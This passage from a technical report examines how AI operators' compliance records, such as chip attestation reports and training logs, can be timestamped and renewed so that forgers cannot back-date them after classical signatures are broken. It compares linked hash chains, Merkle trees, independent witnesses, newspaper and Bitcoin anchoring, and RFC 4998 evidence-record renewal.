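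The operator cannot replace the timestamping authority with its own post-quantum signature. Dilly and Martina point out that such a signature ties the data to whatever date the signer wrote, but doesn't show that the date is true. An operator could sign its whole archive with ML-DSA in 2035 and falsely date every signature 2027, and the signatures would still verify.

Post-quantum algorithms may also weaken. Otto reports that Anthropic published research in late 2026 that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The company said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run, though the method does not break ML-DSA in practice. An archive that must last ten years or more could therefore use two timestamp tokens, one signed with ML-DSA and one with the hash-based SLH-DSA.

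### Linking tokens by hash

The other remedy is older and does not rely on any signature lasting. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that each token should depend on the one before. Bradford and Ray (2007), in *An Online Algorithm for Generating Fractal Hash Chains*, give a short history of the idea. A simple version uses the same kind of formula as Kao's log:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the hash in request number i, and Lᵢ is the link value that the authority puts in the token.

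Suppose the operator's request on 15 March 2027 is number 5,000, and number 5,001 comes from a bank. The bank's link value and every later one depend on the operator's hash. In 2035 a forger recovers the authority's signing key and wants to replace the operator's hash with the hash of a forged report. The forger can recompute every later link value and sign new tokens, but cannot change the token in the bank's files. An inspector who obtains that token can recompute L₅₀₀₁ from L₄₉₉₉, the hash of the operator's report and the bank's hash. The result will match the bank's token only if the report is genuine.

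The operator's own hash chain did not offer this protection, because the operator held every copy and could recompute them all. An authority's chain is useful because its customers have no reason to help the forger, but the inspector still has to know that the bank's token is old. Once the authority's key can be recovered, its signature cannot prove the token's age, so the evidence has to come from how the bank kept the token or from a link value that someone published at the time.

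Linking shows the order of requests, not their times. Maniatis and colleagues explain how authorities fix the times by publishing a link value at intervals, for instance in a newspaper. The service they describe began a new round of requests about every second but published a value only about once a week, so a dishonest authority could misdate a document by several days, but not by much more than a week. That error makes no difference for a report from March 2027 and a break date in 2034. It could matter for an Intel quote if the parties place the P-256 break within days of the quote's timestamp.

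To check a document in a long chain, an inspector might need thousands of hashes from other customers. Authorities avoid this with a Merkle tree, in which they hash a round's requests in pairs, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The proof for one document then contains only one hash per level. A tree of 240,000 documents has 18 levels, so a proof takes 576 bytes with SHA-256.

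Haber and Stornetta also wanted old timestamps to remain valid after the algorithms behind them failed. According to Geihs (2018), in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*, their first method had a flaw, which they corrected in a 1993 paper with Dave Bayer. The corrected method is to obtain a new token, covering the original data, its signature and the old token, before the old token's algorithm fails.

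### Why hashes are harder to break

Linked timestamps and post-quantum tokens both fail if a forger can defeat the hash function. Shor's algorithm does not help with this, because it exploits a regular mathematical structure in RSA and elliptic curves that SHA-256 lacks. The best known general attack on a hash is a faster form of trial and error. TimeBinder's *Can Quantum Computers Break a Bitcoin Timestamp?* (2026) also predicts that quantum computers will threaten signatures but not SHA-256, although TimeBinder sells timestamps that depend on this. The accounts described earlier of the December 2026 discoveries point to elliptic curves, and none mentions SHA-256.

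In the most damaging attack, called a second-preimage attack, a forger would take a genuine token and find a new file with the same hash as the original. A forger who could do this in 2035 could attach any token from 2027 to a false report, and neither linking nor a post-quantum signature would reveal the substitution. The attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm. A million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Even if each carried out a billion steps a second, they would need about ten billion billion years.

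The easier attack is to find a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash. In theory, a quantum computer could do this in 2⁸⁵ steps. It would also need a table of about 2⁸⁵ hashes, which would fill more than a billion billion gigabytes, in a kind of memory that it can search directly. Without such a memory, a forger would probably do better with ordinary computers.

An operator could exploit a collision by writing two versions of its own training log with the same hash, timestamping the honest one in 2027 and presenting the other in 2035. A collision in the timestamp's hash would not be enough to replace a chip's report in this way, because the false version would also need a valid signature from the chip. The operator would have to find two reports that share the hash the chip signs, perhaps by varying the 64 bytes that the operator is allowed to fill in. AMD's P-384 signatures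 normally use SHA-384, for which finding a collision takes about 2¹⁹² attempts on ordinary computers.

These estimates do not apply to older hash functions. Researchers have produced collisions for SHA-1, and Entrust's service still accepts it for compatibility with old systems. Adams and colleagues say an authority should refuse a hash function it knows to be weak, but an operator should not rely on the authority to do so.

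### What researchers have proved

A timestamping system may still be insecure even if its hash function resists known attacks. A forger might publish a value in 2027 that is not yet the hash of anything, then later construct a file and a path of hashes connecting the file to that value. Since the early 2000s, Ahto Buldas and several co-authors have studied whether this is possible.

Geihs describes their early approach as a game with two stages. The attacker first publishes any values it chooses. Later it receives a document it could not have predicted, and it wins by producing a valid path from that document to one of the published values. The document has to be unpredictable because the attacker could otherwise have timestamped it honestly in advance. A false chip report is unpredictable only because of its signature. In 2027 the operator could have written every other byte, but it could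 not have known the signature without the chip's key.

The game treats future documents as random and measures the attacker's average success, so a scheme could pass even if certain documents were easy to back-date. Later work by Buldas and others uses a stricter definition, in which an observer sees every hash the attacker computes. Whenever the attacker publishes a value, the observer must be able to list every document the value covers. The attacker wins by later producing a valid timestamp for a document not on the list.

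Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann proved in 2017 that a timestamping scheme based on Merkle trees meets this definition under three main assumptions. The first is that the hash function is "preimage-aware", which roughly means that anyone who produces a usable hash value already knows an input that leads to it. The second is that a building block of the hash function is ideal, which no real function is. The third is that a public repository reliably shows when each root appeared.

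The proof limits the attacker's chance of success, and the limit rises with the amount of data. If the authority publishes q roots and each tree has room for N documents, the limit is about the same as for an attacker who makes 2 × N × q separate attempts to defeat the hash function. For the fictional operator, one tree a day with room for 262,144 reports would amount to about 1.9 billion attempts over ten years, far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ needed to find a SHA-256 collision.

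Geihs also analyses authorities that sign their tokens, using a security game very close to retroactive forgery. Each authority's key is valid for a fixed period, after which the attacker receives the private key. The attacker wins by producing a valid proof for a document that no authority timestamped on the claimed date. Geihs proves that the attacker's chance of winning is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each authority's signature while that authority's key is valid. If there are 65,536 authorities and the chance of breaking each one's signature is 2⁻¹²⁸, the attacker's chance of winning is at most 2⁻¹¹².

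The proof assumes that authorities sign the correct time and that the archive obtains each new token while the previous one is still secure. The second assumption is hard to satisfy when the date of the break is secret. Suppose an authority's P-256 certificate is valid until 2030, but someone learns to recover its key in 2027. The chance of breaking that signature within its validity period is then close to one, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. The hash-based scheme makes a similar assumption about when each hash function fails, but there is much less reason to think that SHA-256 has already been broken in secret.

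### What authorities offered in 2026

Post-quantum timestamp tokens were still hard to get in 2026. Dilly and Martina found no service that offered the formats they wanted to test, so they ran their own token issuer. It took an average of 5 to 7 milliseconds to make an ML-DSA token, compared with 35 for RSA, but the stored evidence was two to four times as large. The experiment had no independent source of time, so it measured how much time and storage the tokens needed but didn't test their value as evidence.

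The existing commercial products were at an early stage. Mobile-ID's *Trusted PQC TSA & Long-Term Evidence* (2026) describes a post-quantum timestamping product as a "controlled pilot" in July 2026. *Free Quantum-Resistant Timestamping API (Dual-Signature and Bitcoin)*, posted by sasasavic in late 2025, announced a small public service that signs each hash with both P-256 and ML-DSA, but it was a free test version. Relying on a provider with so little history to protect ten years of compliance records would be risky.

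Post-quantum signatures also lagged outside timestamping. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that the research organisation MITRE found them behind post-quantum key exchange, which was already in products. In the EU, authorities that issue qualified timestamps also have a reason to keep to approved algorithms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025), supervisors presume that an authority meets the legal requirements if it follows certain standards, which require signature and hash algorithms that comply with a common European list. An authority may also show compliance in other ways. An operator that wants both the legal presumption and a post-quantum signature therefore needs a provider whose post-quantum service has qualified status, by either route.

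An operator can obtain RSA tokens now, without waiting for such a provider, and add a post-quantum token later, as long as it does so before anyone can recover the authority's RSA key. For Intel quotes and Ed25519 logs, waiting is the greater risk, because a post-quantum token issued in 2028 would be too late if someone could recover the keys that signed them in 2027.

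## What do independent witnesses add to a timestamp?

An ordinary timestamp token depends on one authority's honesty and one signing key, and after the break date a forger needs only the key. A witness is a party, independent of the record keeper, that stores or countersigns a hash of the records. In the example of linked tokens, the bank became a witness by accident because its token depended on the operator's hash. An operator can also arrange witnesses deliberately by publishing a hash where many people keep copies, asking several parties to countersign it, or putting it in a public blockchain.

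In each design below, the fictional operator hashes its 240,000 daily reports into a Merkle tree and gives the witnesses only the 32-byte root. The witnesses learn nothing about the chips, and ten years of daily roots take up about 117 kilobytes.

### Printing a hash in a newspaper

The oldest of these designs needs no signatures. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reason that to show a document is older than a given moment, someone must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. They suggest printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements, because libraries keep old newspapers on microfilm indefinitely. May (1994) quotes a message from the team, which by then had been printing a weekly root in the Sunday *New York Times* for over two years. A new company, Surety, then sold the service.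 In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, one of the inventors explains that every bit of the printed number depends on every request Surety has received since 1995.

To check a report in 2035, an inspector hashes it, combines the result with the other hashes on its path, and compares the final value with the one in a library's copy of the newspaper. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says this check needs no keys or certificates and no help from Surety. Surety is the vendor, but the claim follows from the method. Surety also hashes each file with two different functions, SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160, in case one fails.

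To back-date a report to 2027, a forger would have to replace the page in every library the inspector might visit. Bribing Surety or the newspaper in 2035 would not be enough, because neither can change the copies that libraries already hold. But Maniatis and colleagues describe printing as fairly expensive and time-consuming, so a service prints one value for all its customers only about once a week.

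Maniatis and colleagues also warn that the inspector must check that the service published only one value for the period. Otherwise, an operator working with a dishonest service could write an honest and a false version of its own training log in 2027, have the two roots printed in different newspapers, and choose between them in 2035. The operator could not do this with chip reports, because it could not have signed the false ones in 2027.

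### Countersignatures from many parties

Countersigning is much faster than printing. In one of Haber and Stornetta's original designs, the hash of a document determines which of the service's other customers must date and sign it. Bayer and colleagues saw an advantage in this because a set of countersignatures is evidence in itself, whereas a Merkle tree guarantees neither a minimum number of witnesses nor that any of them will keep their records. An archive loses this advantage if it outlives its signature algorithm. Once a forger can recover the witnesses' keys, the countersignatures prove nothing, and witnesses who kept no records cannot contradict a forged countersignature.

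*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) extended countersigning to thousands of witnesses. In its system, CoSi, a timestamping authority collects requests for ten seconds, builds a Merkle tree and sends the witnesses a record of the root and the time. The witnesses check that the time is roughly right and sign. In tests, 8,000 witnesses did this in about two seconds. Before the break date, someone who steals the authority's key and wants to back-date a record must still either control as many witnesses as the inspector requires or show the false record to an honest witness.

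The combined signature is only about 100 bytes long, however many witnesses there are. Each witness has a private key xᵢ and a public key [xᵢ]G, and the inspector adds the public keys together to get a single key:

X = [x₁]G + [x₂]G + … + [x₈₀₀₀]G = [x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈₀₀₀]G

Before the break date, signing for the witnesses' combined public key, X, takes all 8,000 witnesses, because nobody knows the sum of their private keys. After that date, a forger can compute the sum from X, as with any ordinary public key, and that one key is enough to forge the countersignature of all 8,000 witnesses. Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with Ed25519's curve and with P-256, which may be among the first to fail.

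The CoSi timestamp server links the records it signs by hash so that witnesses can keep a log of them if they wish, but it does not keep one itself. In 2035, a witness's own log would be stronger evidence than the countersignatures.

### Five witnesses before and after the break

Suppose five witnesses saw the operator's root on 15 March 2027, and an inspector will accept a root if any three of them support it. Each witness signed it with its own P-384 key, and these keys become recoverable on 1 June 2034, the illustrative break date.

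If the witnesses only signed the root and kept no record of it, a forger in September 2035 can build a new tree containing forged reports, recover three of the witnesses' keys, and sign the new root with the date 15 March 2027, even if every witness is honest. The inspector can ask all five witnesses about the forged root, but they have no record to check it against. Requiring three witnesses only means that the forger must recover three keys instead of one.

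If the witnesses also stored the root, the inspector can ignore the countersignatures and ask each witness what it filed for that day. All five produce the genuine root, which does not match the forged tree. To succeed, the forger would have to persuade three organisations to falsify their files. The inspector should collect the files in person or over a connection with post-quantum authentication, because the forger could also fake a reply that carried only a classical signature.

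Countersignatures made with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA would remain good evidence for as long as ML-DSA is secure, even if the witnesses lost their files or closed down. Three dishonest witnesses that had kept their 2027 keys could still use them in 2035 to back-date a root. Witnesses can reduce this risk by changing keys regularly and destroying the old ones.

| What the witnesses did in 2027 | What a forger needs in 2035 | What proves the genuine date |
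|---|---|---|
| Signed with P-384, stored nothing | Three recovered keys | Nothing from the witnesses |
| Signed with P-384, stored the root | Three witnesses who falsify their files | Three surviving files |
| Signed with ML-DSA, stored nothing | Three witnesses who misuse their 2027 keys | Three countersignatures |

It is safest for witnesses to do both, since files can disappear and ML-DSA may weaken.

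### How many witnesses should have to agree

Requiring more witnesses makes collusion harder but also makes the proof of a genuine record easier to lose. The last column below assumes that each of the five witnesses has a 20% chance of losing its files within ten years, independently of the others.

| Witnesses who must agree | Dishonest witnesses needed to back-date | Lost files that leave a genuine root unproved | Chance that enough files survive |
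|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 74% |

The number also affects whether an operator can get two conflicting versions of its log approved. If three of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of three share at least one member, so at least one witness would have to approve both versions. Adding witnesses without raising the number who must sign can remove this overlap. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the example of a log that needs signatures from three of ten witnesses. People who monitor such a log for false entries need signatures from at least eight, because only a group of eight or more is certain to overlap with every group of three.

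### Witnesses for transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list whose operator is supposed to add entries but never change or remove them. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the operator periodically sends each witness a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries, the root of the log's hash tree and the log's signature. The operator also sends up to 63 hashes to prove that the new tree contains the previous one unchanged. The witness checks this proof, saves the checkpoint and returns a dated countersignature.

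A witness has to keep only the latest checkpoint, which is enough to protect the order of the entries. If the witness works honestly until 2035, its latest root covers every old entry in its original position, and a forger can add a false report only at the end. But the latest checkpoint does not show when the older entries arrived. The countersignature of 15 March 2027 does, but if that countersignature is classical, a forger can imitate it after the break date.

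*Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows witnesses to use either Ed25519 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems. *tlog checkpoint* also recommends it for the log's own signature. ML-DSA-44 signatures are much longer than Ed25519 signatures, but five a day take up only about 4.4 megabytes a year. The countersignature format can also allow a time of zero when a signature is not meant to show a date. The witness protocol forbids zero times, and an inspector should reject a signature with one as evidence of when a record existed.

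Some witnesses, called mirrors, store the log's full contents. Under *Transparency Log Mirrors*, a mirror's countersignature also certifies that the mirror has durably saved those contents and made them accessible. A mirror may not delete old entries unless a retention policy allows it, and the policy can require mirrors to keep entries longer than the log does. The fictional operator's policy should match the ten-year retention period. If each entry is the hash of one report, a year's entries take up about 2.8 gigabytes.

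Valsorda added witnessing to a small public server for encryption keys. The witnesses were free, and requiring two of the three to sign delayed each update by less than a second. However, all three witnesses have Ed25519 keys. One witness also belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which runs the log, so a dishonest Geomys would need only one outside accomplice. This is acceptable in a demonstration, but an inspector of compliance records should count only witnesses that are independent of the operator.

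Public witnesses were not yet ready for ten-year archives in 2026. Google offered witnesses for development and staging, and was still preparing one for production. According to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the company offers ML-DSA keys, but promises to support its test witness only until December 2029 and changes the keys every year. An operator that uses such a witness has to save the countersignatures and the old public keys, along with independent evidence of whose keys they were.

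### Anchoring a root in Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a public ledger that anyone can copy. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of transactions. The block's header contains the hash of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree of the transactions, the time, and a number that the miner varies until the hash of the header falls below a target. The operator can anchor its daily root by putting it in a transaction. Timestamping services usually combine many customers' roots into one, so the customers share one transaction fee.

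Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures control who can spend coins, but proof of work protects its old blocks from changes. In 2035, a forger who has recovered the key to an old wallet can spend its coins, but the transaction will appear in a new block. To put a forged root in a block from March 2027, the forger has to change that block's Merkle root, which changes the hash of its header. The forger must then search, with no help from recovered keys, for a valid new header for that block and every later one until the false chain represents more work than the real one.

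Suppose the honest miners' total computing power stays constant and the forger has k times as much. The honest miners keep adding blocks while the forger works, so rewriting the last y years takes y ÷ (k − 1) years. Rewriting the eight and a half years from March 2027 to September 2035 would take another eight and a half years for a forger with twice the honest miners' power, and about eleven months for one with ten times their power.

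A quantum computer would do little to help a forger replace Bitcoin blocks. In 2025, Bitcoin's miners made roughly 10²¹ attempts a second, or about 2⁷⁹ for each block. Grover's algorithm would reduce the work for one block to roughly 800 billion steps, but a quantum computer has to carry them out one after another. Even at a thousand steps a second, one block would take about 25 years. A million such computers working in parallel would need nine days per block, and the forger would have to replace about 450,000 blocks.

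Broken signatures could weaken Bitcoin indirectly. If thieves emptied many wallets, the price might collapse and most miners might leave, making the remaining ones easier to overtake. But the forger would still have to redo all the work from before the collapse. Thousands of people hold copies of the old chain, and an inspector who has saved one header from just before the break date can reject any chain that does not include it.

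An anchor fixes the time less precisely than a countersignature. Bitcoin's rules only require the time in a block header to be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks and no more than about two hours ahead of other participants' clocks. An error of a few hours matters only if the parties place the break date on the same day as the anchor.

### Other blockchains and Guardtime's service

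Many other blockchains lack this protection. Since 2022, Ethereum's participants have agreed on blocks by casting votes signed with an elliptic-curve scheme. If that scheme is broken, a forger who recovered enough old voting keys could easily create a false history, and only copies of the real chain would expose it. Members of a private ledger such as Hyperledger Fabric also normally approve entries with classical signatures, and fewer copies of the ledger exist.

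Dilly and Martina discuss a proposal by Brînzea and colleagues to record the serial number and hash of every timestamp token in Ethereum or Hyperledger Fabric. An inspector could then recognise a token with an invented serial number even after the timestamp authority had closed. But the inspector has to query the ledger, so the evidence is lost if the ledger disappears. A public ledger also adds fees and a delay.

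Guardtime, an Estonian company, combines linked hashes with newspaper notices. Every second, its servers merge customers' hashes into one root and add it to a growing tree called the calendar. About once a month, the company publishes the calendar's top value in newspapers. Until publication, a customer's token depends on Guardtime's classical signature. Afterwards, the customer can replace the signature with a path of hashes to the published value, so the token no longer depends on any key. The operator should do this promptly, because completing the path requires hashes from Guardtime, which may not exist in 2035.

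| Design | Who must cooperate to back-date a root by several years | Cost to the operator | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notice | Holders of every copy the inspector might check | Share of an advertisement | About a week |
| Classical countersignatures, no stored roots | Nobody after the break date | Little or nothing | Seconds |
| Post-quantum countersignatures or stored roots | As many witnesses as must agree | Little or nothing, plus storage | Seconds |
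| Bitcoin anchor | Miners with most of the computing power, for months or years | Share of a transaction fee | A few hours |
| Guardtime token with a path to a published value | Holders of every copy the inspector might check | Service fee | One second, or about a month if Guardtime is dishonest |

### What can go wrong with witnesses

Like a timestamping authority, a witness confirms only that a hash existed, not that the record behind it is true or that the operator submitted every report. If the operator omitted the 2,000 chips with forbidden firmware, its transparency log would grow by 192,000 entries a day instead of 240,000. An inspector who knew the number of chips would notice the gap from the checkpoints. The operator could hide the gap by adding random hashes, but it could not produce valid reports matching those hashes before the break date. An inspector should therefore request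 a sample of the reports while the chips' signatures are still secure.

Witnesses and logs also shut down. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that a public log of website certificates went offline on schedule in January 2026 after running without downtime. Its archive is still available as a torrent, a file that users copy from one another, so it will last only as long as somebody keeps sharing it. Most organisations that witness a root in 2027 will have no particular reason to keep it until 2037 unless a contract or a law requires them to.

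Witnesses that look independent may fail together. If all five in the earlier example store their files with the same cloud company, and the only risk is a 20% chance that this company loses them, the chance that at least three files survive is 80%, not 94%. A government could also order three witnesses in its own country to falsify their files. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into regional groups and requiring enough signatures within each of several regions, so that a region with many witnesses cannot meet the requirement alone. They also warn against letting anyone join as a witness, because an attacker could enrol many fake ones.

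### Which AI records had outside witnesses in 2026

Meta provides the clearest example among large AI companies. WhatsApp users can send messages to Meta's AI models on servers designed to prevent Meta from reading them. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), Cloudflare keeps an append-only log of hashes of the software, models and prompts on these servers, and dates and signs each entry. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), an outside security review, also describes Cloudflare as the keeper of the logs.

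If someone recovered Cloudflare's signing key in 2035 and signed a false entry for March 2027, Cloudflare's own copy of the log would contradict it. The log also covers the AMD processors' certificates, so it could expose a false one. But it records which software Meta approved, not what each machine reported from hour to hour. Cloudflare is also the only witness, and the log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so an inspector has to trust that Cloudflare has not changed it.

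Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware that runs some of Apple's AI features, but names no outside witness for it. Apple also promises to publish the software, and researchers who keep copies could notice if someone later changed the published version.

Google relied on an outside auditor to check the design of the first release of its Private AI Compute service, and promised more transparency later. NCC Group's *Public Report* covers the cryptography of the service's log. An auditor who reviews a log's design does not witness its contents on a particular day, and so could not tell an inspector in 2035 whether an entry from March 2027 was genuine.

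None of these arrangements covers the fictional operator's chip reports or the signed results it receives from NVIDIA's and Intel's verifiers. An operator that wants outside evidence for these records should arrange its own witnesses and send them a daily root that covers both types.

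## How can an existing archive be re-signed, and what can no longer be saved?

Suppose the fictional operator arranged no witnesses in 2027. On 3 January 2028 it holds 87.6 million chip reports from the previous year, and the only evidence of their age is in its own storage. The chips cannot sign these reports again, because a new report would describe the firmware of 2028. Re-signing therefore means using a stronger algorithm to add a new signature or timestamp that covers the old records and their original signatures. The operator has to do this before the break date, which it does not know.

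### From a list of records to one timestamp

Dilly and Martina describe in detail what an archive should collect and protect. Adapted to the operator's reports, the work has seven steps:

1. List the records. Ten thousand chips should have produced 87.6 million reports in a year, so the operator can count the gaps. If it timestamps the list too, it can later show that a gap already existed in January 2028 and that nobody deleted those reports before an inspection.
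2. Collect the validation material, which here means 10,000 chip certificates, the manufacturer's certificates above them and the current revocation data.
3. Check every signature and certificate, and write down the result and the rules applied. Reports that fail stay in the archive with the failure noted, because removing them would look like concealment.
4. Make a package for each report, containing an identifier, the report's hash, the chip's signature, the certificates, the revocation data, the result of the check and the rules. Then hash the package.
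5. Combine the 87.6 million hashes into a Merkle tree.
6. Send the root to an independent timestamping authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm, and store the token.
7. Renew the token before its algorithms fail.

In step 4, Dilly and Martina require an encoding with only one possible reading. If the operator simply joined the fields, chip number 447 followed by day 11 would give "44711", and so would chip number 4471 followed by day 1. Two different packages would then have the same hash even if the hash function had no weakness. Putting a label or length in front of each field prevents this.

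Step 3 takes the longest. Dilly and Martina measured a tenth of a second for a full check of an RSA-signed file. At that rate, 87.6 million checks would take about 102 days one after another, while hashing the reports at a gigabyte a second would take less than two minutes. An operator that fears an early break date can instead collect the validation material, timestamp it together with the unchecked reports on the first day, and timestamp the results of the checks later. Delaying the checks loses little, because an inspector can repeat the arithmetic of a signature check at any time. The operator has to timestamp the revocation data before the break, because that data's own signatures are usually classical and someone could forge them afterwards.

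Changing any field in a package changes its hash, which then no longer leads to the same root, so a forger would need a new token with an old date for the new root. Dilly and Martina also note that new forgeries may still appear outside the archive. If a business rival produces a report in 2035 showing forbidden firmware on chip 4471, the operator can answer with the report for the same hour that was in its tree in 2028.

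If the signature-checking software was faulty, the evidence preserves the wrong result, along with any report someone had already forged. Dilly and Martina's prototype also leaves part of the design untested. It hashed each signed file as it arrived, without the separate package of results and rules, and timestamped files one at a time.

### Signing every record or only the root

Kao compares three ways of moving an audit log to post-quantum signatures.

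The first, hybrid signing, adds a post-quantum signature to every new record beside the classical one. An inspector checks both, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. This suits usage logs, which the operator signs with software it can change. It does not protect existing records, and the operator cannot use it for chip reports unless the manufacturer can give the chips a second key. A forger can also avoid the post-quantum signature by backdating a false record to before the operator introduced hybrid signing. To prevent this, the operator also has to timestamp its older records.

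In the second method, a service with a post-quantum key signs each old record individually. The third, root anchoring, groups the old records into Merkle trees and signs only the roots. Kao's example uses batches of 4,096 records. The table applies Kao's signature sizes and approximate speeds to the 2027 reports. Its figures for a single timestamped root come from Dilly and Martina. The times cover signing only.

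| Method | New signatures | Extra storage | Signing time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign each report with ML-DSA-65 | 87.6 million | 290 GB | 4.9 hours |
| Sign each report with SLH-DSA-128s | 87.6 million | 688 GB | 203 days |
| Sign batches of 4,096 with ML-DSA-65 | 21,387 | 5.7 GB, nearly all of it trees | About 4 seconds |
| Timestamp one root with ML-DSA-65 | 1 | 5.6 GB for the tree, 31 KB for the token | Under 10 milliseconds |

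ML-DSA-65, the middle of ML-DSA's three sizes, has 3,309-byte signatures. A tree over 87.6 million reports has 27 levels, so the proof for one report contains 27 hashes, or 864 bytes with SHA-256.

These savings depend on the file format. Dilly and Martina's XML records grow by about 215 bytes per level, so a record for one report in this tree would take about 37 KB, including the token and its certificates. Storing one for every report would take 3.2 terabytes, eleven times the space needed to sign each report individually. The operator should store the tree and the token once, and produce a record only when someone asks about a particular report.

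Kao suggests signing recent, valuable records individually and anchoring the older ones in a hash tree. Individual signatures are more convenient because each record can be checked without the tree, but they are hardly better evidence, since a forger has to break the same post-quantum signature or hash function in both methods. Signing the root of the tree is therefore enough for chip reports.

A more serious problem is that the operator may run the re-signing service. In Kao's second and third patterns the signature contains no time, and Kao's security argument assumes that the service was honest and that nobody had altered the log beforehand. An inspector needs to establish both when the operator runs the service. Kao proposes running it inside a hardware security module or a trusted execution environment, the isolated machine described earlier. That protects the key from thieves, but the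 module will sign whatever records the operator gives it. The proof that the isolated machine ran the right program is also an attestation report, normally with a classical signature, so it needs the same protection as the other reports. An outside timestamp on the root avoids most of this, because the inspector no longer has to trust the operator about the date.

### Two kinds of renewal

The token from January 2028 will also need renewal, because the authority's certificate will expire and ML-DSA or SHA-256 may weaken. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, specifies a file format for this situation. The file, called an evidence record, holds the first timestamp and every later one, and the format defines two procedures for adding more.

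Timestamp renewal is the easier procedure. The operator hashes the old token and obtains a new token for that hash. It does not need to read any reports, so one request renews the protection of 87.6 million of them. This is enough when the old token's signature algorithm is weakening or the authority's certificate is about to expire.

If the tree's hash function is weakening, the operator needs hash-tree renewal. The operator rereads every report, hashes the reports and all the old tokens with a stronger function, builds a new tree and obtains a token for the new root. The dates below are illustrative.

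| Date | Reason | What the operator hashes | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | First protection | All reports from 2027 | A |
| January 2033 | The certificate behind token A will soon expire | Token A | B |
| January 2036 | SHA-256 is weakening | All reports from 2027, tokens A and B | C |

To verify one report in 2037, an inspector checks all three tokens. Token A must cover the report through the original tree, B must cover A, and C must cover the report and both older tokens. B and C must also each have been issued while the previous token's algorithms were still secure.

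Timestamp renewal would not have been enough in 2036. Someone who could find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given report could replace the genuine report in the old tree with a false one, and the root and tokens A and B would still match. Token C prevents this because it also covers the report under a different hash function.

Hash-tree renewal is quick to compute. Ten years of reports fill about one terabyte, which a computer could hash in 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Obtaining the original data is harder. Kao's usage records contain only hashes of the model, code and input data, so rehashing the records leaves those inner SHA-256 hashes as weak as before. The operator would have to find each model and dataset, hash it again with the stronger function and include the new hash. If the operator has deleted a model, it can no longer strengthen the link between that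 model and its records.

Deleting chip reports is less of a problem, because removing one from an archive doesn't affect the proofs for the others. The operator can therefore delete reports as their retention periods end.

Gondrom and colleagues also provide a field for certificates and revocation data, but no timestamp covers it. Validation material stored only there would be open to later changes. The packages in step 4 avoid this by including the material in the hash.

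Renewal has to happen before the failure, and the standard leaves the archive to watch for signs of weakness. After the secrecy of 2026, an operator may prefer to renew on a fixed schedule. A new token signed with another key protects against theft of the old key, but not against a broken algorithm if both tokens use the same one. For that, the operator needs a token that uses a different algorithm before the break occurs. An operator that cannot count on a warning should obtain tokens using both algorithms at the start.

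Bouncy Castle, a widely used open-source cryptography library, supports both renewal procedures, according to its documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. Dilly and Martina did not test renewal, so their measurements cover only the first token.

### What the proofs require of the archive

Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, in *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, set out to prove that evidence records are secure. Because an archive may run indefinitely, their model limits an attacker's computation per unit of time, rather than in total as ordinary cryptographic proofs do. The attacker can continue for as long as the archive exists. The paper aims to show that no such attacker can tell the real archive from an ideal one that is secure by definition, except in periods when one of the services has failed.

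According to Dilly and Martina, the result holds only if the archive checks the earlier timestamps at each renewal. An authority stamps any hash it receives, including the hash of an invalid token. Suppose the authority behind token A had revoked its key in 2031 because of a leak. If the archive missed the revocation, it could renew a forged token in 2033, and the new stamp would make the forgery look well preserved. An inspector in 2037 can repeat the check only if the archive kept genuine revocation data from 2033.

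This condition is awkward for compliance records, because the archive usually belongs to the party being inspected. The operator could give the job to someone else. *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes timestamping authorities, which stamp hashes without checking the data behind them, from notaries, which first examine the documents, signatures or earlier timestamps. A notary is more likely to catch a mistake, but it must receive much more data, some of it possibly sensitive, and a dishonest notary can backdate documents.

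In some of these schemes, the notary replaces the old evidence with a new statement that carries the original date. An inspector then cannot check whether the notary examined the old evidence properly, so a single careless or dishonest notary can make the whole history unreliable. The operator should keep all the old tokens, even if a notary offers to replace them.

MoPS is a set of methods that an archive can switch between without starting again. Weinert and colleagues recommend the tree format of RFC 4998 for storing large numbers of documents, and simpler chains of timestamps where people retrieve single documents. The operator might keep all its reports in trees, then move a few thousand into separate chains if those reports became the subject of a lawsuit.

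The model behind the proof for evidence records also assumes that the attacker's computing power per unit of time stays fixed for the life of the archive, so it cannot represent someone who acquires a quantum computer in 2034. *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, 2016) removes this restriction for a general timestamp-based scheme similar to evidence records. In its model, the attacker can become faster, learn new algorithms and switch to a different kind of computer. As in the game described earlier, the attacker receives each authority's key once the key expires. The attacker can also choose an expired hash function's outputs for any data nobody has hashed before.

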